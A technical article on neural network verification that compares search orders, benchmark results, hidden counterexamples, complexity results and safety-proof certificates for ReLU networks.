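On a violated instance, however, the number of bounds a verifier computes can depend on its search order. If the only counterexample lies in one of the 1,024 cases that ten rounds of splitting produce, a verifier that works level by level computes between 1,024 and 2,047 bounds to reach it. One that goes straight to the right case computes 21, one for the whole instance and two for each level.

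The results for Oliva mostly fit this argument. Zhang and colleagues compared it with a baseline that uses the same bounds and the same rule for choosing ReLUs but opens cases in the order they arrive. On violated instances that both tools solved, Oliva's median speed-up was about 2.5 times on one CIFAR-10 network and 3 times on another. On safe instances, the two tools took about the same time.

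Oliva's headline speed-up of 80 times comes from instances on which the baseline ran for about 1,000 seconds, the time limit. Where the baseline had not finished by then, the true speed-up is larger. On one MNIST instance, Oliva took about 50 times as long as the baseline, presumably because the instance is violated and the baseline happened to reach a counterexample early.

The simpler version of Oliva solved 539 of the 690 instances, and the baseline solved 276. Most of the additional instances should be violated ones, since searching in a different order can't shorten a proof of safety, but the table of solved instances doesn't list violated and safe instances separately.

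Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, do separate them. They ran Oliva, α,β-CROWN and two versions of their own tool, BMiner, on 500 instances with a limit of 1,000 seconds. The table totals their counts for five networks.

| Tool | Violations | Proofs | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oliva | 44 | 284 | 172 |
| α,β-CROWN | 7 | 364 | 129 |
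| BMiner, exponential search | 8 | 366 | 126 |
| BMiner, gradient search | 12 | 373 | 115 |

Oliva found six times as many violations as α,β-CROWN but proved 80 fewer instances safe. Unless one of the tools gave wrong answers, at least 37 of the instances that α,β-CROWN left undecided had violations.

Seven violations is a poor result for α,β-CROWN, which found nearly every known violation in the competition. It normally relies on a graphics processor, but this machine had eight processor cores and apparently no graphics processor. As in the earlier Oliva experiments, the instances may also come from near the boundary, where a quick attack is less likely to succeed.

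Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, changed the order in which the verifier explores branches by using Monte Carlo tree search, a method used in game-playing programs. It mostly follows branches that look promising but sometimes returns to ones it has rarely visited. Their tool, ABONN, solved 248 of 336 CIFAR-10 instances, while a baseline with the usual order solved 76. On 216 MNIST instances, ABONN solved 149 and the baseline solved 154.

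Fukuda and colleagues also compared times on violated and safe instances separately for two networks. On the MNIST network, ABONN was faster on violated instances and about level on safe ones. On the CIFAR-10 network it was faster on both, which the counting argument does not allow for. They suspect that the new order led to better choices of which ReLU to split. But in their published algorithm, the rule that chooses the ReLU uses only the current case, so the order should not affect its choices. They leave the question for later work.

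Finding violations also depends partly on luck. ABONN follows the same search path every time, and on one violated instance it found no counterexample even when Zhang and colleagues let it run past 1,000 seconds. A version of Oliva that makes some random choices found one when they ran it several times.

### Skipping cases instead of reordering them

BMiner can save time on proofs because it doesn't compute bounds for every case on the way down the search tree. The "verdict boundary" in the paper's title is the depth at which the bounds become good enough to close a case, and is unrelated to the radius. Skipping cases depends on the bounds getting steadily better with each split. Ren, Zhang and colleagues checked this on α,β-CROWN's search trees. On four of their five networks, the bounds never got worse along 97% to 99% of the paths, and on the fifth, along 72%.

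Suppose a branch needs 20 splits before the bounds prove it safe. Ordinary branch and bound computes bounds 21 times, once at each depth from 0 to 20. The exponential version of BMiner tries depths 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. The proof fails at 16 and succeeds at 32, so BMiner searches between them, trying 24, 20, 18 and 19. That makes 11 calculations in total. On one test instance, its measured average was 11.2 calculations for branches of 16 to 40 splits.

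The gradient version of BMiner estimates the next depth to try from the bounds it has already computed. For example, if the bound is −2 at the start and −1.5 after four splits, it has risen by 0.125 per split and should reach zero at depth 16, so BMiner tries that depth next. This brought the average down to 6.3.

The gradient version was on average 17% to 29% faster than α,β-CROWN, depending on the network. At best it took 44.7% less time, and at worst it took 16.7% longer because it had overshot and had to go back.

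Skipping bound calculations can save at most just under half the work of a proof if the closed cases stay the same. A proof with n closed cases needs at least n bound calculations, one for each, and ordinary branch and bound makes 2n − 1. Reordering has no such limit on violated instances, which is why speedups by factors of 80 appear there and not in work on proofs.

### Violations that take as long as proofs

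Finding a violation saves time only if the method can stop early, and the method in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) mostly can't. It checks barrier certificates, which are functions that work like a fence around the safe states of a moving system such as a robot. If the system can never cross the fence from the inside, it can never reach an unsafe state. When a ReLU network serves as the certificate, the fence consists of many flat pieces. The method lists every region of the network that the fence passes through before it checks the regions for a crossing, so it needs the full list even when the certificate is faulty.

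Tests of 24 networks on four systems found 17 valid certificates and seven faulty ones. The median time was 88 seconds for the valid certificates and 774 seconds for the faulty ones. The longest run took 8.6 hours and ended in a violation.

The time depends mainly on network size, and the faulty certificates were mostly among the larger networks for their system, so the result above doesn't mean faults are harder to find. For example, on a system with three variables, a faulty network with two layers of 64 units took 500 seconds, while a valid one with two layers of 96 took 19,686 seconds.

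### Runs that end without an answer

The wildfire study counted undecided instances as zero seconds. König instead counted each instance a tool failed to solve as 3,600 seconds if another tool had solved it. By this method, α,β-CROWN averages 814 seconds on the CIFAR-10 ReLU networks and a rival tool, BaDNB, averages 116, so BaDNB looks seven times as fast.

The unsolved instances account for practically all of α,β-CROWN's mean time of 814 seconds. It solved 1,828 of the 2,364 instances that at least one tool could solve, and the other 536, counted at 3,600 seconds each, bring the mean to about 816 seconds by themselves. (König's tables give the mean as both 814 and 818.) The instances that α,β-CROWN solved can have taken only a few seconds on average. The same calculation for BaDNB, which solved 2,332, gives about 68 seconds per solved instance. BaDNB was the better tool on these networks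 because it solved more instances.

Many instances went unsolved for reasons unrelated to their mathematical difficulty. König ran every tool with its default settings, as an ordinary user would, and α,β-CROWN stopped with an error on many CIFAR-10 instances. Neurify, which runs on CPUs, averaged 1,964 seconds on the MNIST networks but only about 7 seconds on the instances it solved. Most of its failures were on networks whose input format it doesn't accept.

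*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses α,β-CROWN to check circuits, the parts of a network thought to carry out one task, and excludes timeouts from its robustness rates. With 45 seconds of branch and bound per instance, 1% of instances timed out on MNIST and 5% on TaxiNet, a network for steering aircraft on the ground. Excluding 5% of instances can shift a rate by at most five percentage points. In the wildfire study, the share of safe blur instances could be anywhere from 27% to 89%, and excluding timeouts would hide that range behind a single figure of 72%.

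Older comparisons often pooled proofs and violations as well. Bunel and colleagues gave Reluplex, a solver from 2017, two hours on one processor core for each ACAS Xu property. It solved 79.26% of them, which matches 149 of 188 properties. Their own best method solved 98.40% within one hour, which matches 185. The pooled percentages don't show whether Reluplex mostly missed proofs or violations. The best competition tools of 2026 solve every ACAS Xu instance, though on much faster machines.

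Fast runs do not always succeed, either. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested eight verifiers for ordinary programs on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, which contains 912 pieces of neural network code in C. They know the correct answer for each because they either built the code to have that answer or tried every possible input.

Checking the code matters because rounding can break a property that holds mathematically. The function x/(|x| + 1), which some networks use in place of ReLU, always increases with x in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, it gives 0.9375 for an input of 15 but 0.93749994 for the larger input 15.00000286.

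On average, the eight tools answered 11% of the instances correctly and 3% wrongly, so about one verdict in five was wrong. More than half of the runs without a verdict hit the 900-second limit, but almost a third ended within the first few seconds, as did nearly all the runs that gave wrong verdicts. A mean run time over every run would mix these early failures with quick correct answers and make the tools look faster than they are.

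## What undecided instances can hide

An instance that no tool settles may be safe but take longer to prove than the time limit allows, or it may have a counterexample that the attacks missed. Most people guess that it is safe, because attacks are quick and find most of the known violations. That evidence leaves out violations nobody has found, so researchers can test the guess only on instances whose answers they know in advance.

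### Planting a counterexample

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, made such instances by training small networks to misclassify one chosen point and classify nearly everything around it correctly. For each network they drew 20 random points and gave each a random label, 0 or 1. The allowed inputs for each point form a box that extends 0.2 or 0.5 from it in each dimension. In ten of the boxes they planted a counterexample, a second point close to a corner with the opposite label. The other ten have none, so developers can't assume that every instance is violated.

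The training then has two conflicting goals. One part of the loss raises the wrong label's score at the planted point until it exceeds the right label's by 0.01. It stops there because larger leads made the counterexamples easier to find. The other part is adversarial training. In each of 5,000 rounds, a PGD attack searches every box for misclassified points, and the network is trained to classify them correctly. These corrections kept bringing back mistakes that earlier rounds had removed, so each round also trains on the points from the last 300 rounds.

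Hiding the counterexamples required both the cap on the lead and the memory of earlier rounds. With both in place, an average of 5.8 to 10 of the ten planted counterexamples stayed hidden on four small convolutional networks. Without the cap, the average was at most 1.2, and without the memory it was zero.

Finally, Zhou and colleagues attacked the finished networks with PGD, taking 5,000 steps from each of 1,000 starting points, and with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. They kept only the boxes in which neither attack found a violation, leaving 206 of the 260 planted instances, in 25 of the 26 networks.

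The misclassified regions are tiny. On one network with 25 inputs and boxes extending 0.5 in every direction, the planted points lay on average 0.00026 from the nearest correctly classified input. A cube extending 0.00026 in every direction would fill about one part in 10⁸² of the box. The regions may extend further in some directions, but random sampling has practically no chance of hitting one.

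### False proofs on the planted instances

Zhou and colleagues gave four verifiers 100 seconds per instance. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT wrongly reported the same ten instances with planted counterexamples as safe, all on two networks with average-pooling layers. When the two verifiers split the input box instead of the ReLUs, they made seven and four such errors, respectively. The 2023 competition version of Marabou gave 29 false proofs, including 19 on the 20 planted instances for vision transformers. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave none, but neither could read the vision transformers.

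α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed together because both compute their bounds with the auto_LiRPA library, which mishandled pooling layers whose windows overlap or leave gaps. Its developers have since fixed the bug. Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weaker evidence than it looks if they share code. The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown.

A verifier that makes no errors on these instances may still have bugs. Zhou and colleagues deliberately added faults to α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT and tested the faulty verifiers on four of the networks. One fault made the verifier discard a random share of the new cases in every round of splitting. The verifier produced no false proofs until that share reached 38% to 45%.

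The verifiers rarely found the planted counterexamples. When splitting on ReLUs, α,β-CROWN found about ten of the 206. On the two vision transformers, it found none of the 20 planted counterexamples and proved none of the 20 other instances safe, so a user could not tell from its output which instances had planted counterexamples.

### The competition versions

The 2026 competition included a new SoundnessBench with 60 instances on two networks, one of them with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The table uses counts from Ladner and colleagues. Its last column compares each tool with α,β-CROWN, which found 45 counterexamples, so at least 45 instances are violated.

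| Tool | Counterexamples | Proofs | Penalties | Undecided | Of these, violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 45 | 14 | 1 | 0 | – |
| Vibecheck | 39 | 14 | 0 | 7 | at least 6 |
| n2v | 14 | 0 | 0 | 46 | at least 31 |
| NeuralSAT | 13 | 14 | 8 | 25 | at least 24 |
| PyRAT | 7 | 14 | 0 | 39 | at least 38 |
| CORA | 0 | 14 | 0 | 46 | at least 45 |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 11 | 0 | 49 | at least 45 |

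At least 38 of the 39 instances that PyRAT left undecided are unsafe. The benchmark's proposers built it to produce this result, so the proportion is not evidence about ordinary networks.

Five tools each proved exactly 14 instances safe, so the instance α,β-CROWN got wrong is probably violated too. α,β-CROWN's penalty, like NeuralSAT's eight, may be for a false proof or a faulty counterexample.

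Whether a counterexample stays hidden also depends on the tool. SuperSimple's PGD attack found no violations, while n2v, which also uses PGD, found 14. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the benchmark and knew how the counterexamples had been hidden, but Vibecheck found 39, which suggests that a tool can do well without that knowledge. Zhou and colleagues had expected new attacks to succeed on their instances, and they recommend retraining the networks against each new attack.

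The 2025 edition used a single feedforward network, and every instance was violated, according to Kaulen and colleagues. A developer who knew this could spend the whole time limit on attacks and never attempt a proof. In 2026, that strategy would leave the 14 safe instances undecided.

### A counterexample that one tool found

Some ordinary benchmarks also contain violations that most tools miss. On the traffic-sign networks, where PGD has no gradient to follow, only three of the 13 tools found any violations. The clearest case is instance 39 of the Challenging Certified Training benchmark, where Vibecheck found a counterexample in 4.2 seconds and every other tool left the instance undecided or did not attempt it. Without Vibecheck's result, the instance would have looked like a safe one that no tool had yet proved.

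Instance 39 probably comes from the hardest group in the benchmark, the instances that had previously timed out. Kaulen included three of these for each network, and they seem to be the last three in each block of ten, judging by α,β-CROWN's solving times, which generally rise within each block. Instances 27, 39 and 59 are all violated, and if this ordering is right, all three had previously timed out.

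α,β-CROWN and SuperSimple both found counterexamples for 27 and 59 in the competition. Kaulen's earlier run used α,β-CROWN's standard settings, while its developers chose the settings for the competition, which may explain the difference. On this reading, at least three of the 18 former timeouts are violated, and the other 15 are still undecided.

### Attacks that use the verifier's bounds

A verifier can keep looking for counterexamples while it works on a proof. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, the 2023 paper that introduced the training method for the benchmark's networks, describes a verifier that runs the network on the input in the box where each linear lower bound is lowest. In the toy network of Bunel and colleagues, the case x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 has the bound −(x₁ + x₂), which is lowest at (2, 2). Running the network there gives −4, which violates the rule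 y > −3, so the attempted proof has produced a counterexample. The paper adds a gradient attack that restarts with random step sizes and momentum and stops early if success looks unlikely.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, turned the whole branch-and-bound search into an attack, BaB-Attack. It searches on-off patterns of the ReLUs instead of inputs. Once a pattern fixes every ReLU, a solver can find the network's lowest output for that pattern exactly. There are too many patterns to try them all, so the attack splits several ReLUs at once, computes a bound for each case and drops those the bounds prove safe. It picks some of the remaining cases at random, favouring those with the lowest bounds, and splits them again. A mixed-integer solver then searches the most promising cases.

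A second search starts from a near miss, an input that almost violates the property. It frees the ReLUs whose states differ most among the near misses and keeps the others fixed, and the solver then looks for a lower output nearby. On one digit classifier, the first search alone found violations for 6 images, and the two together found them for 31.

The 2022 experiments covered six image classifiers with 10,000 test images each. Three strong attacks had failed on 3,200 of the correctly classified images, and neither α,β-CROWN nor a mixed-integer solver had proved them safe. BaB-Attack found counterexamples for 88 of the 3,200, or 2.75%, with a limit of one hour per image. Six other attacks that search the input space directly together found counterexamples for at most 11.

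The share of open images that BaB-Attack broke varied widely between networks. It broke 20 of 47 on one digit classifier and 1 of 265 on a classifier for everyday objects. On the remaining images, it usually came closer to a violation than the other attacks did, which weakly suggests that some of those images have violations too.

BaB-Attack later became part of α,β-CROWN, according to Zhang's conference slides, *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks*. It is unclear whether the 2026 competition settings switched it on, but α,β-CROWN missed instance 39.

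The mix of safe instances and violations among those left undecided can also depend on the tool. In the 500-instance comparison by Ren and colleagues, at least 29% of the instances α,β-CROWN left undecided were violations that Oliva found. BMiner's proofs show that at least 89 of the 172 instances Oliva left undecided were safe.

ACT's developers say that its search draws on Oliva, ABONN and BMiner, but in the 2026 competition it found only 14 of the 33 known violations on the CIFAR-100 benchmark and 4 of the 127 on CORA. It did not enter SoundnessBench.

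### The range that remains

If a benchmark has N instances, of which V are known to be violated and U are undecided, the true share of violated instances lies between V/N and (V + U)/N. It is at the lower end if every undecided instance is safe, and at the upper end if every one is violated.

On the certified-training benchmark, the tools together found 12 violations and 27 proofs and left 21 of the 60 instances undecided. The violated share is therefore between 20% (12/60) and 55% (33/60). Dropping the undecided instances gives 31% (12/39), which is right only if they are violated at the same rate as the others.

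Each new counterexample raises the lower end of the range by 1.7 percentage points, and each new proof lowers the upper end by as much. If the instances are listed in the order they were sampled, then in Kaulen's longer run α,β-CROWN had already settled six of the 21 undecided instances. Publishing those six answers would narrow the range from 35 points to 25.

These 60 instances overrepresent hard cases, so the range doesn't describe the six networks as a whole. Kaulen's full run gives a range of 23% to 31% for their correctly classified images. For the wide network with a radius of 2/255, where timeouts were most common, the range is 13% to 29%. If that network were compared with another, either could have the higher percentage, depending on the true answers for the instances that timed out.

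Where the true value lies within a range depends on how often the proof search fails on safe instances and how often attacks miss violations, and nobody can measure either rate directly. Suppose 300 of 1,000 instances are violated and the proof search fails on 210 of the 700 safe ones. If attacks miss 2% of the violations, 6 of the 216 undecided instances are violated, or about 3%. If they miss 20%, 60 of the 270 undecided instances are violated, or about 22%. Planted counterexamples show that attacks can miss a large share of violations, but not what share they miss on unmodified networks.

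Zhou and colleagues needed two special techniques and 5,000 rounds of training to keep their counterexamples hidden, which suggests that such counterexamples seldom arise by accident. But ordinary adversarial training also removes the violations that PGD can find, so those that remain may be unusually hard to find.

The proofs also need checking, because a false one makes the range of possible violated shares too narrow. On the ViT benchmark, if α,β-CROWN's 123 proofs are correct, between 0% and 38.5% of instances are violated. ACT's 200 unsat answers would put the share at zero, but only if every answer that no other tool has confirmed is correct.

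## What worst-case theory predicts, and what the size of safety proofs shows

Complexity theory gives a reason to expect that no verifier will solve every instance quickly. It also distinguishes violations from proofs of safety by how long an answer takes to check. The competition measures how long an answer takes to find, so the gap it shows between violations and safety proofs does not illustrate that theoretical difference.

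### Two classes of question

Theorists sort yes-or-no questions by how the time to answer them grows with the length of the question. A question is in the class P if some program always answers it in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length. It is in NP if every yes answer has a certificate, which is evidence of polynomial length that a program can check in polynomial time, and in coNP if every no answer has one.

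The problem of deciding whether some allowed input breaks the rule is in NP, because a violating input is a certificate. Deciding whether the rule holds for every allowed input is the same problem with the yes and no answers swapped, so it is in coNP.

An NP question is NP-complete if a program can translate every other NP question into it in polynomial time. A fast method for one NP-complete question would therefore give a fast method for every NP question. Katz and colleagues stated in 2017, in the paper that introduced the solver Reluplex, that the violation question is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found flaws in both halves of the proof and repaired them. Because the violation question is NP-complete, the safety question is coNP-complete.

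### Why a violating input never has to be long

The first half is flawed because it does not bound the length of the certificate. Katz and colleagues proposed to guess an input, run the network on it and check the output. But inputs are real numbers, and their argument did not rule out networks whose only violating inputs take an enormous number of digits to write down.

Sälzer and Lange guess the state of each ReLU instead, which takes one bit per unit. If the guess is "on", the unit's input must be at least zero and its output equals its input. If the guess is "off", the input must be at most zero and the output is zero. The remaining conditions are all linear, so a program can solve them in polynomial time. In the toy network from the first section, the guess "a on, b off" leaves a linear problem with (2, 2) as one solution.

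In a longer version, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) also prove the missing bound on the length of the input. If a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one of polynomial length. Every violated instance therefore has a violating input short enough to serve as a certificate. The result applies to exact fractions, and even a short fraction may need more digits than the 32-bit numbers most verifiers use can hold.

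Nobody knows of a comparable certificate for safety. If every safe instance had a short proof that a program could check quickly, NP and coNP would be the same class. Most theorists doubt this, but no one has proved that the two classes differ.

### How a logic formula becomes a network

The second half of the proof translates 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete question, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses, each joining three variables or negated variables with "or". The question is whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. Sälzer and Lange use an example with three clauses:

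(A or B or B) and (not A or B or not C) and (not B or C or D).

The network has one input per variable, 1 for true and 0 for false. It computes "not A" as 1 − A. For each clause, it adds the three terms and computes 1 − max(1 − sum, 0), which is 1 if at least one term is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The output is the sum of these clause values, so it reaches 3 only if every clause is true.

| A | B | C | D | Clause 1 | Clause 2 | Clause 3 | Output |
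|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

In the last row, every input is ½, so each clause adds up to 1.5 and counts as true. This happens for any formula, even one that no choice of true and false can satisfy. The network therefore needs a test that each input is exactly 0 or 1.

Katz and colleagues used max(ε − x, 0) + max(x + ε − 1, 0) for a small number ε, and required the result to lie between 0 and ε. Sälzer and Lange point out that every x from 0 to 1 meets that requirement, so the test lets ½ through. Their replacement is

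z = max(½ − x, 0) + max(x − ½, 0) − ½,

which is 0 only when x is 0 or 1. At ½ it gives −½. If the specification demands z = 0 for every input as well as an output of 3, a violating input exists exactly when the formula has a solution. (Katz and colleagues repaired their own test in a different way in an extended version of their paper.)

The network has one ReLU per clause and two per variable, so its size grows in proportion to the formula's. A verifier that was fast on all ReLU networks would therefore be fast on all 3-SAT formulas, and hence on every problem in NP.

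### Restrictions that leave the question hard

Sälzer and Lange show that the question stays NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. It also stays NP-hard if the weights and biases can only be one negative number, zero or one positive number.

*Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that verification is NP-hard even for ReLU networks only four units wide, and even if a fixed margin separates the safe cases from the violated ones. In practice, though, the margin predicts difficulty well. In *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017) found that both true and false properties were easy to settle when the margin was large and much harder when it was small.

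*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) addresses the objection that only networks with finely tuned weights are hard to verify. It concludes that exact verification remains hard even after random Gaussian noise is added to every weight and bias of an adversarially chosen network.

Verification takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs is fixed, because a verifier can try every combination of their states. It also takes polynomial time if both the number of inputs and the number of layers are fixed. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple method for the second case, which lists every region of the input space on which the network is linear and solves the verification problem on each. With d inputs, h hidden layers and at most n units per layer, there are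 at most on the order of n to the power hd regions.

For an ACAS Xu network, with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units, that comes to 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹. This is far below the 2³⁰⁰ combinations of ReLU states but still too large to be practical. The wildfire detector's monotonicity instances have a single input, which may help explain why α,β-CROWN left none of them undecided. However, Froese and colleagues prove that the question is NP-hard even for networks with one input if they may have any number of layers.

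### Why the theory sets no gap in solving time

If an exact verifier settles every instance of a given size within some time limit T, it takes at most T to find a violation or prove safety at that size, because every run ends in either "violated" or "safe".

The same holds if the guarantee covers only one kind of instance. Suppose a verifier always finds a violation within T seconds if there is one. If it has found none after T seconds, the user can stop it and conclude that the instance is safe, so safe instances are also decided within T seconds.

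Suppose instead that the verifier always proves a safe instance within T seconds. If it has found no proof by then, a violation exists, and the user can find one by fixing the ReLUs one at a time. The user fixes the first ReLU on and runs the verifier for T seconds. If it finds no proof, a violation remains and the ReLU stays on. Otherwise, the user fixes it off. After repeating this for every ReLU, the user solves one linear problem to get the violating input. For an ACAS Xu network, this takes at most 300 runs and one linear problem.

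So no theorem can show that the best possible method needs much longer for safe instances than for violated ones in the worst case. The measured gap exists because the fast methods for finding violations aren't guaranteed to find every one. PGD finds nearly all the known violations in many benchmarks, but a user who assumed an instance was safe because PGD found no violation would be wrong whenever it had missed one. SobolBox's unsat answers carry a similar risk.

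In theory, lucky guesses can help more on violated instances than on safe ones. A verifier that guessed every ReLU's state correctly would finish quickly on a violated instance, but on a safe instance guessing can shorten the work only if a short proof exists. If NP and coNP differ, then for any format of safety proof, some safe instances need proofs whose length grows faster than any polynomial in the instance's size, and a verifier that writes its proofs in that format must be slow on them. However, no one can build a verifier that always guesses correctly, and real verifiers can take as long on a violated instance as on a safe one.

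The competition's times also cannot confirm or refute these worst-case predictions, because the theorems describe how time grows as instances get longer without limit, while the main track has 3,373 instances of fixed size.

### Logic formulas in the competition

The SAT ReLU benchmark tests the tools on the hardness construction itself. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester generated 50 random 3-SAT formulas with a solution and 50 without, and turned each into a network with one hidden layer. The formulas have between 2 and 100 variables and between one and five clauses per variable, so the largest possible network has 700 hidden units. The first output reaches 1 only if every clause is true, and the second is above zero unless every input is 0 or 1. A violation is an input that makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0.

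The time limit was about 100 seconds per instance. The table uses the 2026 counts of Ladner and colleagues, and the number of undecided instances is calculated from those counts.

| Tool | Violations | Proofs | Penalties | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT, Bright (each) | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| CORA | 49 | 50 | 1 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 50 | 39 | 0 | 11 |
| ACT | 50 | 1 | 0 | 49 |
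| NNV, n2v (each) | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| SobolBox | 49 | 0 | 0 | 51 |
| SuperSimple | 34 | 31 | 14 | 21 |
| nnenum | 28 | 3 | 0 | 69 |
| Agate | 0 | 1 | 42 | 57 |

On the same 100 instances, NNV and n2v found every violation but proved no instance safe, while four other tools showed no gap between finding violations and proving safety. The gap therefore can't come from the instances alone.

The result for NNV and n2v also illustrates the stopping argument. In all 50 cases where either tool gave no answer on this benchmark, the instance was safe, so a user who took no answer to mean "safe" would always have been right. But on SoundnessBench, which has hidden counterexamples, most of the instances that n2v left undecided were violated.

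The formulas are also small. There are about 10³⁰ ways to assign true and false to a hundred variables, too many to try, but programs written for logic formulas often handle thousands of variables. So the fact that four general-purpose verifiers solved all the formulas is not evidence against worst-case hardness.

SuperSimple's 31 proofs may come from rounding errors. The tool computes bounds without splitting, and such bounds should not be able to prove any of these instances safe if the networks follow the construction above. Setting every variable to ½ satisfies the first condition for any formula, and the straight lines that replace the ReLUs allow the second output to be 0 there. In exact arithmetic, the lower bound on the second output is therefore at most zero, and zero counts as a violation. A tiny rounding error could push the bound above zero and produce an unsat answer. SuperSimple's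 14 penalties fit this explanation, because the same error on a satisfiable formula would produce a false proof. However, the published results don't show whether the penalties were for false proofs or for faulty counterexamples.

### What a safety certificate contains

A verifier that splits an instance into cases has already computed most of what a safety certificate contains. *PICID* (2025) describes the usual format. The proof for a violated instance is the violating input, while the proof for a safe one is a tree that branches on the state of one ReLU at a time. Each leaf, where a branch ends, holds a list of numbers showing that the case contains no violation.

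The toy network shows what those numbers do. The rule is y > −5, so a violation needs y to be at most −5. In the case x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, the first ReLU is on and b is 0, so two equations hold:

x₁ + x₂ − a = 0 and y + a + b = 0.

Adding the two equations gives x₁ + x₂ + y + b = 0. But x₁ and x₂ are each at most 2, y is at most −5 and b is 0, so the left side is at most −1 and can't be zero. The certificate for this case is the pair of multipliers (1, 1), so the checker adds each equation once. In the other case, a is 0 and the first equation becomes −x₁ − x₂ − b = 0. The multipliers are again (1, 1), and the sum is again at most −1. The whole safety certificate consists of one split and four multipliers, all equal to 1.

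Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear conditions has no solution. A checker can use them regardless of how the verifier found them. It confirms that the cases cover both states of every ReLU the tree splits on, adds up the equations using the multipliers, and compares the result with zero.

In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) build these certificates during the search. Verifiers constantly tighten the limits on individual units, and a checker can't trust the tightened limits without proof, so the method records the combination of equations that derives each one from the original limits. In one case of their worked example, both ReLUs are on, so the second unit's input must be at least 0. Combining the five equations, with one multiplier for each, shows that it is at most −2, so this case is impossible.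 PICID also describes lemmas. Each lemma records a limit on one unit that follows from a limit on another, and it holds everywhere in the tree below the point where the verifier learned it.

### How large the certificates get

For ACAS Xu, each leaf of a safety proof needs roughly 305 multipliers, one for the input of each of the 300 ReLUs and one for each of the five outputs. Stored as 64-bit numbers, they take up about 2.4 kilobytes, compared with 40 bytes for a counterexample. Checking a leaf uses each of the network's roughly 13,000 weights about once, as does running the network on a counterexample. Checking a safety proof therefore takes about as much computation as checking one counterexample per leaf, plus the work of checking any lemmas.

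With 1,000 leaves, the proof would take up 2.4 megabytes, and checking it would take about 13 million multiplications, which a computer can do in a fraction of a second. With a million leaves, it would take up 2.4 gigabytes. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with Oliva, more than half of the instances had search trees of 50 to 1,000 cases, and about half of the cases in such a tree are leaves. On instances like those, checking a safety proof takes roughly 25 to 500 times as much computation as checking a counterexample, though the amount is still small.

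Ordinary branch and bound computes 2n − 1 bounds to close n cases. The checker still has to examine all n cases, so it avoids fewer than half of the bounds. Most of its advantage comes from skipping the search for good slopes or multipliers, which the certificate already lists.

Each leaf can always have a short certificate, because the theorem about linear problems that limits the length of a violating input also limits the length of the multipliers. A proof can therefore become very long only by having very many leaves. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) uses exact fractions for the multipliers, which would rule out rounding errors in proofs. The competition doesn't check for those errors.

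Many safe instances need only one leaf. On the toy network, for example, straight-line bounds prove y ≥ −4 without a split. The certificate is the choice of lines, and a checker repeats the bound calculation once. All of SuperSimple's proofs are of this kind. Excluding the doubtful ones on SAT ReLU, it has 513, about a quarter as many as α,β-CROWN. For these instances, a safe answer is nearly as easy to check as a counterexample, whether or not NP equals coNP.

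The size of a certificate is in some ways a better measure of difficulty than solving time, because it doesn't depend on hardware, startup time or an attack stage of fixed length. But it does depend on the tool's bounds and choice of splits, so it gives only an upper limit on the size of the shortest proof. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) is about making the proofs smaller, and notes that verifiers commonly do little splitting and rely on tightening bounds instead.

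The competition collects no certificates for unsat answers. Ladner and colleagues name them as a long-term goal and cite a growing body of research, including work by Isac and colleagues, by Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer on generating and checking such proofs, and by Elboher and colleagues on producing them with simplified versions of the network. Certificates would settle cases like ACT's 200 unsat answers on the vision transformers, but the multipliers above work only for networks made of linear pieces, and those transformers contain other functions.

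### The refuted hypothesis

Theorists have often assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) to get concrete figures for how slow the hardest instances must be, because NP-completeness doesn't provide them. Under ETH, which Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999, the time to solve 3-SAT grows at least as fast as 2 to the power cn, where n is the number of variables and c is a positive constant.

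The hypothesis is false. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released an algorithm that refutes it, and Anthropic independently published another the same month, according to Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the exponent of the new running time as proportional to n log log n/√(log n). That grows more slowly than n but eventually faster than n to the power 0.99, so the saving is slight.

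Froese and colleagues had used the hypothesis to show that listing all the linear regions is essentially the best possible method. They derived that the exponent of the network size has to grow in proportion to the number of inputs when the number of layers is fixed, and in proportion to the number of layers when the number of inputs is fixed. The latest version of their paper is dated September 3, 2026, and both statements have lost their basis.

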